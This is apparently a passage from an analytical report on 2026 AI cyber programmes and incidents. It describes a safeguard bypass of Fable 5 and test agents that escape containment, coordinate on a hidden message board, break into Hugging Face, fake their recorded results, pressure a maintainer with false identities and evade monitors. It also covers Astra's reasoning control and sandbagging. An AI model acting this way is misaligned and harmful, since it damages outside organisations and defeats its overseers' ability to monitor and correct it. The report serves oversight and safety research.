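The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is harder to dismiss. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. One project can't settle whether it is, and curl had been so heavily audited that there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this area lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. Both save time for maintainers, who had little to spare.

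### What 13 firms disclosed

Mosk, at Queen Mary University of London, measured the programme's effect on the public record of software flaws. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese technology firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms are a useful comparison because none could ever have had access.

Mosk uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Mosk estimates that access raised log(1 + *N*) by 0.784, where *N* is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, after removing each firm's usual level and any change common to all firms that month. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures by Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. This measures the effect of access only if disclosures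 in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Project Glasswing.

| Comparison group | Period | Relative increase at Glasswing firms |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| 27 Chinese firms that Mosk identified by name | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |

The choice of Chinese firms is a weakness because Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what anyone may share abroad. A constant difference in the rules would not bias the estimate, but a tightening of the rules in spring 2026 would. Mosk found no sign of one. He also tested a false launch date a year earlier and found no effect, which suggests the two groups were not already diverging.

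The 26 large non-Chinese firms are more similar to the Glasswing firms, but the 40 percent figure is less certain. It is significant only at the 10 percent level on Mosk's main test, though a second test, designed for small groups of firms, gives stronger support. The comparison covers only two months of access because it stops in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme. In those months the gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms was also fairly modest, at about 27 and then 68 percent above its February level, so timing may explain part of the difference between 40 and 120 percent. Some of the 26 firms may have been among the organisations that Anthropic admitted to the programme in April without naming, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

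Neither comparison isolates the model's effect. Anthropic chose the firms and gave them credits as well as access, so the estimates combine the effect of a better model with that of a larger budget. The firms' own security teams accounted for only about a third of the additional disclosures, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outside researchers, who did not have Mythos Preview, roughly tripled. The clearest sign of the model's effect is that the number of flaws the firms found internally rose from about four a month to 32.

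A count of disclosed flaws does not measure how many flaws remain, or how many a firm has found but not disclosed. The 13 firms' extra disclosures came to roughly 470 a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that all partners had found by late May. Mosk's finding that vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before has the same problem, because his data include only flaws that were fixed and disclosed. The count also does not measure whether users installed the fixes.

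It also does not show that attacks became rarer. The share of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that were exploited fell, but mainly because the firms disclosed more flaws. The number of exploited flaws, about 6.5 a month for the whole group, did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-day exploits they used that summer, so any benefit would take longer to appear.

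### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of this kind. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch.

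Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers that could block a request or an answer. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than in any earlier release. A user who got slightly past the classifiers would then usually get only harmless help. The classifiers would also refuse legitimate requests from programmers and defenders more often.

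Anthropic kept the Fable and Mythos names for later models. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as again the same underlying model. By then, the restricted models were no longer the only ones skilled at hacking. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to the public with safeguards on, so it increasingly restricts unfiltered use of its models rather than access to one exceptional model.

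Access has also become cheaper and more formal. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse. In October it opened three access tiers that security teams can apply for, and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them.

### The suspension of Fable 5

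Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government intervened. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that Anthropic received an export-control directive on the evening of Friday 12 June, which cited national security without giving details. It barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

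According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

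If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers only what they already had, and a worldwide shutdown was far out of proportion. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the directive contained no reasoning to compare with the company's account. In any case, a rule about nationality was a poor remedy for a faulty filter, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the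 old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

- to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards before a broad release;
- to notify officials promptly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

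Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a broader reason for the return, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A developer could not test a model against that criterion in advance. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

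The episode showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. The proposal would be more useful if someone other than the developer assigned the scores.

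### Objections to the arrangement

Project Glasswing let a private company decide whose software would be searched first. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control because it divides a strategic technology between countries, though no government imposed it. Anthropic partly accepts the point. At launch, it suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be better suited to run the work. It has since given more organisations access, but still vets them itself.

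Large firms also benefited first. Anthropic argues that many other organisations rely on these firms' software, so a repair at Microsoft or Cisco protects customers who never had access to the model. This is a good argument for starting with large firms, but it does little for a small supplier whose code nobody at a large firm will search. Anthropic directs such suppliers to its publicly available models and the tools it has released for searching code with them.

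Mosk found some evidence of a wider benefit. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. But the numbers per researcher are small, and part of the decline may reflect an earlier trend.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Epoch AI's analysis gives him some support on finding flaws but not on exploiting them, where several outside benchmarks show Mythos with a clear lead. Anthropic says that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk,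 and promises to publish much more once patches are widely installed. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a particular flaw for a few months, but a weaker reason to withhold a comparison of how many flaws Mythos Preview and an earlier model find in the same code on the same budget. Such a comparison would address Schneier's main claim without putting users at risk.

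## Tests that reached real systems, and what the testers changed

In July 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each found that models running with reduced safeguards in cyber tests had attacked real systems or tried to deceive real people. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must produce a working exploit for it. The agents ran on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, and a research model that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and collaborate with other agents. For this test, OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or each other.

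According to OpenAI's technical report, both barriers had already failed in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using the service to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had brought the service down, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

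Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI's responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or see why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

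Agents started running their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers (the server instances that process datasets) and had copied four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

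Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert revealed that agents had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they concluded that OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July.

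### Why the agents did it

Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent has to use does not allow an attack. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. On those figures, an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

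OpenAI also blames its own training. Its staff reviewed old training runs and found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed the surrounding infrastructure during runs that contributed to the research model. Some of this behavior had earned rewards. One agent, for example, had to recreate a hidden program, but it got access to the original, copied it and received a good score. OpenAI thinks the message board grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which taught agents that working together helps. CyberScoop reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

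OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. This is hard to accept because, by OpenAI's own timeline, agents had been using improvised message boards since May and had taken over the same internal service in an ExploitGym run only two weeks before the attack.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis on the same day as OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of the research model. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined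 in. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because it might produce a method of cheating that helped everyone on the board, and because they were inclined to help other agents.

OpenAI says the agents targeted Hugging Face to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

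This disagreement affects how to prevent such behavior. If the agents were looking for solutions, OpenAI could remove much of the incentive by keeping solutions off the internet. If they were trying to understand the scorer, any system that might contain information about the scoring becomes a target, and developers cannot list all such systems in advance.

No one who examined the incident found an intention to do damage for its own sake. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. In *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Schneier rejects some observers' suspicion that the companies were staging failures to advertise how powerful their models are, and says the companies need much better security.

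### What the outside investigators could check

The METR and Redwood investigation is an early example of third-party verification after an incident rather than before a release. OpenAI invited the three investigators to its premises for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August, once to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and once to supply missing transcripts. The visits totaled six days. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

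The return visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, some of which they already had, selected by whether an agent had used the main message board. The second method was better because it also included agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack. In all, the investigators had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had also locked away from its own researchers.

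Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that OpenAI had restricted the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators say that the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but that virtually all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The limits on subject matter were more important than the dates.

| Question | Who examined it |
|---|---|
| What the agents did and how they reasoned, 7 to 13 July | METR and Redwood, as well as OpenAI |
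| How training produced the behaviour | OpenAI |
| Why earlier alerts did not stop the tests | OpenAI |
| What agents did in OpenAI's systems after 13 July | OpenAI and security advisers, including CrowdStrike |
| Whether the planned fixes are adequate | OpenAI |

According to The Decoder, METR thought such an investigation should cover more, with independent researchers tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's fixes address the causes, which could take weeks or months. No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's explanation of how the behaviour arose, though it may well be right. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

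OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published analysis, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, whereas the private version had over 100. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they flag in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, a conflict that any invited investigator would face. They admit that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Some of their findings are awkward for OpenAI, which is some evidence that they were independent on the questions they were allowed to ask.

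Agents had developed a way to fake the recorded results of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked results. All the cases found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out larger ones designed to leave no trace. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is compatible with the investigators' finding if OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded results that were false. In that case, the logs could still mislead someone relying on them to learn what an agent had done.

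The investigators estimate that their data covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Without its help, they could not have covered so much material in six days.

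Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR also gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

### The incident at AISI

AISI's incident began with internet access it had granted on purpose. Its staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases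 only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference between the models is less certain than these rates (21 and 3 percent of runs) suggest, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines concerned. The activity had gone undetected for three days because AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment soon enough. It had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with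 alignment training.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made three changes. It reported on 1 October that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. In August, AISI had also promised to check that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

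In October AISI described the work as a first phase, with more still to be done, and resumed most of its evaluation activity. In August it had also committed to auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and to an outside review by METR, though AISI and METR were still discussing the review's scope. On 23 October AISI published a separate analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. By early December it was reporting results from a harder range, as *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes.

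### Anthropic, Meta and a shared contractor

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems, and it later found a fourth, from January. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies it as Irregular, an Israeli start-up, and also links the firm to incidents at OpenAI and Meta. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*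 that OpenAI has said its incident involving Irregular was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. When several developers rely on one tester, a weakness in its environment can affect all of them.

### Faulty set-ups and the models' own part

The incidents have several causes in common, although the details differ.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test environment | OpenAI | AISI | An outside partner |
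| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Allowed on purpose | Left open by mistake |
| Problem with the tasks | Many were impossible | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Instructions did not say which systems were in scope |
| Delay before the tester noticed | 11 days after agents reached the internet | Three days | About seven months in the January case |

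These incidents seem to reflect the models' own behavior as well as operational mistakes and bad instructions. In July, Anthropic came close to attributing them to the mistakes alone, because it thought its models had taken the real internet for part of a simulation. In follow-up experiments, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and was willing to risk harm to finish the task. AISI also found that agents overstepped in some runs even when they had correct instructions.

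Newer models are safer, but they still sometimes take severely harmful actions. In a simulated version of a badly configured exercise, Mythos 5 did so about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation. Even if the true rates are much lower, an evaluation with hundreds of runs would still produce some harmful actions. Because outside testers cannot retrain the model, they can only control what it can reach and how soon someone notices a harmful action.

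### Rebuilding the test environment

OpenAI now runs high-risk model code inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, so that a single unknown flaw should no longer be enough to allow an escape. It also wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

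That claim is plausible, but a faster alert would not have been enough. An alert did reach OpenAI's staff on 27 June, and they investigated, correctly identified the evaluation responsible and let it continue. A new rule may therefore be more valuable than the monitors. OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also paused some model training, and later used the incident to create a test of how Astra behaves when offered a similar opportunity.

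Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its new ones on the records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitor reached the same wrong conclusion. A monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. It is safer to judge a test by what the agent is doing to other systems than by the agent's explanation.

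Tighter containment also makes tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a model without it may score below its true ability. Testers have to switch off the classifiers that block hacking, but not every safeguard. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. An instruction to stay within the exercise need not make a model worse at it, so testers could keep that instruction while removing the classifiers.

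Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them on 31 August under new rules. According to Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards must isolate them, provide no internet access by default, check the environment's security beforehand and monitor the models throughout. ITPro adds that before the test begins, testers must have the model look for weaknesses in the environment while they supervise it closely. Testers must also check whether each task is possible.

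These rules are sensible, because a model with its safeguards off is as dangerous in a contractor's building as in the developer's. But the developer's own containment is too low a standard for outside testers to copy, since the most damaging incident of the summer took place in OpenAI's environment. The requirements should depend on what the model can do, not on what containment its developer already has. Even AISI, which had several teams working on its new environment and support from the National Cyber Security Centre, needed about two months to resume most of its work, and a small firm may not be able to afford that. If the developer alone decides which firms meet the standard, it can also exclude a tester whose findings it dislikes.

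## Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a Critical rating

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day, rated the model Critical on 1 September, and began releasing it on 3 September with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. At each step, OpenAI relied mainly on its own tests.

### Safeguards on suspicion

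The August conclusion came from expert judgment and a few days of internal evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

OpenAI still changed its requirements for Astra immediately. The company requires automated monitoring of RL training and evaluations in which any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools. After the August finding, OpenAI extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools, such as coding work by its own staff. It also applied its strictest security rules to all Astra workloads.

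If OpenAI had waited for proof, these requirements would have started on 1 September, and a model that turned out to be Critical would have spent another 25 days in training, testing and internal use under weaker controls.

Whether it is worth acting on suspicion depends on the stakes. Suppose the model has a probability *p* of being Critical, and precautions cost *C* and prevent an expected harm of *H* if it is. The precautions are worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. As an invented example, suppose a poorly contained Critical model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage over those 25 days, and precautions would remove that risk. *H* would then be $200 million, and precautions costing $50 million would be worthwhile if *p* was above 25 percent. Requiring proof before acting in effect requires *p* to be close to 100 percent, whatever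 the stakes.

"Cannot rule out" does not give a probability either. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how likely it thought a Critical rating was in early August, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would act on a 5 percent chance or only on a 50 percent one.

The rule also works only if the developer tests early. Astra presumably had its abilities before OpenAI's few days of testing, but the stricter requirements began only with the results. A developer that tests late could follow the rule and still leave a Critical model under ordinary controls for weeks. For Astra, the controls that OpenAI had introduced after the Hugging Face break-in covered part of that gap.

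### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes the tests behind the rating. Astra scored 100 percent on one of them, ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the official fix, and must develop an exploit.

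ExploitBench scoring is generous. A grader checks for 16 steps towards a full exploit and combines the results of five attempts at each flaw, so one complete success earns full credit. A model that succeeded in only half of its attempts would still get full credit for about 97 percent of the flaws.

OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw from its training data and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time. The drop from 100 percent does not measure the effect of contamination alone, because the second figure appears to be a plain success rate, without credit for partial progress or for the best of five attempts, and the newer flaws may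 be harder to exploit.

During this second test, Astra found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Those exploits are closer to the Critical definition than either test score is, because both tests were meant to measure the exploitation of known flaws.

OpenAI later ran some of the same tests on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that it released on 22 September and rated High. The comparison gives some idea of where the company sets the threshold for Critical.

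| Test | Astra (Critical) | GPT-6 Sol (High) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws | 100% | 81.7% |
| Newer version, 20 recent flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro, finding flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| Sandbox Bench, breaking software that helps confine code | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The two tests OpenAI built itself separate the two models much more clearly than the older public benchmarks do. Sandbox Bench is the test most relevant to containment. Its 22 targets resemble software in OpenAI's own systems, including programs that control what can leave a network, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components because containers and hardened virtual machines provide further layers behind them. But those layers matter much more when a model can break nearly half of the targets.

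The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and a widely used operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. On the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and within 12 hours had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

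The browser took longer. Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI's description of the work as autonomous seems fair because the request contained no technical help, although a strict reader could call it human intervention.

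OpenAI does not specify which of the two Critical criteria Astra met, but its summary of the finding matches the first, which concerns zero-day exploits in many hardened systems. The internal tests in the system card all concern individual pieces of software, not an organisation's whole network, so they provide little evidence about the second criterion, which concerns complete attacks.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) raises the separate concern that OpenAI's launch announcement reported the highest score Astra achieved at any effort setting. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Using the best score is a problem in an advertisement, because customers may never see that performance, but it is the right way to decide whether a model has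 crossed a threshold, because an attacker would use the best setting.

### Ruling out Critical for GPT-6 Sol

The GPT-6 Sol decision also shows what evidence OpenAI considers enough to rule out Critical capability. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna were both below the threshold. Its main reason was that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High, and that GPT-6 Luna did worse.

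This is a sensible shortcut if the earlier rating was right. However, OpenAI reports only automated tests for the two new models, and no long expert-supervised runs like those that produced the best evidence about Astra. GPT-6 Sol also scored 5.5 percent on recent flaws, so the company must have judged that an occasional success on a known flaw does not raise enough suspicion to require Critical safeguards.

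### The argument for release

OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a model rated Critical once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards met this standard for both misuse and unauthorised action.

OpenAI considered three catastrophic misuse scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial controls, and an intrusion into international finance that causes billions of dollars in losses. It relies on its usual layers of safeguards to prevent all three. To guard against unauthorised action by the model, it relies first on the model's tendency to stay within its instructions, and then on monitors.

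The argument has at least four premises, and OpenAI supports each mainly with its own measurements.

| Premise | OpenAI's main evidence | Production safeguards in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Astra itself refuses most harmful cyber requests | Prompts designed to defeat its refusals | Off |
| The model and its filters together stop attackers | Old and new bypass techniques | On |
| Astra rarely exceeds its authority | Honeypot and other tests of obeying restrictions | Off |
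| Monitors catch it when it does | Sabotage that testers told Astra to attempt | Monitors were the subject of the test |

The ExploitBench results that OpenAI published on 1 September also reflect Astra without its default production safeguards, with the fuller access that vetted defenders get through Daybreak Blue. They show what Astra can do, which is the right basis for a capability rating, not what an ordinary customer could get from it.

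To test the second premise, OpenAI used automated attackers that could read Astra's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. One part of this effort took an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time. Techniques that worked on earlier models did not produce working exploits on ExploitBench. The automated attackers did find new techniques that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. The company accepts that some technique will probably always work across many kinds of forbidden request, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive. The premise is therefore that attackers will give up or get caught, which nobody can fully test before release.

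For the third premise, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model complete the final step. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, 53 percent fewer than the 73 flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged run, Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read private messages. In another, it altered a safeguard to deploy unreviewed code. Astra was also more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to search for credentials.

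The fourth premise is the weakest. Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and has much more control over what it writes there. When testers told the models to follow constraints in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of mid-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent. Monitors did much better when they saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning. In a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems, Astra almost never got sabotage past a monitor that saw everything and was set to raise many alarms. But it sometimes prevented the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses from paging the security team.

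OpenAI replies that Astra's better behaviour makes up for this loss of visibility, but the evidence for that better behaviour partly depends on the same visibility. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour largely from the models' written reasoning. If Astra writes down less that could incriminate it, some of the fall in flags may come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This is less likely for the most serious flags, because deleting data or disabling a monitor also shows up in the model's actions. It is a larger concern for deception, where the written reasoning may be the only evidence.

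OpenAI is fairly open about the remaining risks. The monitors on customer use run alongside the model instead of approving each action first, so a harmful action may be over before they intervene. For some API requests, the system can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI also concedes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming on a test. When testers told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions and hide it, a monitor built to detect this caught less than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

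That kind of deliberate underperformance could not have inflated Astra's cyber rating, which is already the highest, but it makes OpenAI's lower ratings for Astra in biology and AI self-improvement harder to rely on. OpenAI reports this behavior only in tests where it told Astra to underperform.

OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model will behave well. It has not published the limit, so a future release could rest on the same argument with even less monitoring.

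OpenAI also says it ran tests afterwards and found that the production safeguards it already had in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, that is good evidence for the safety of the public product. But those safeguards do not protect internal evaluations, which run with them off.

### The honeypot test

OpenAI designed one test in response to the Hugging Face attack. The test used the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation the July agents had been running, with a second copy of each answer planted in the surrounding infrastructure. To get this copy, a model had to attack a system outside the task, which took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. A well-behaved model should leave the copy alone, however often it fails at the real task.

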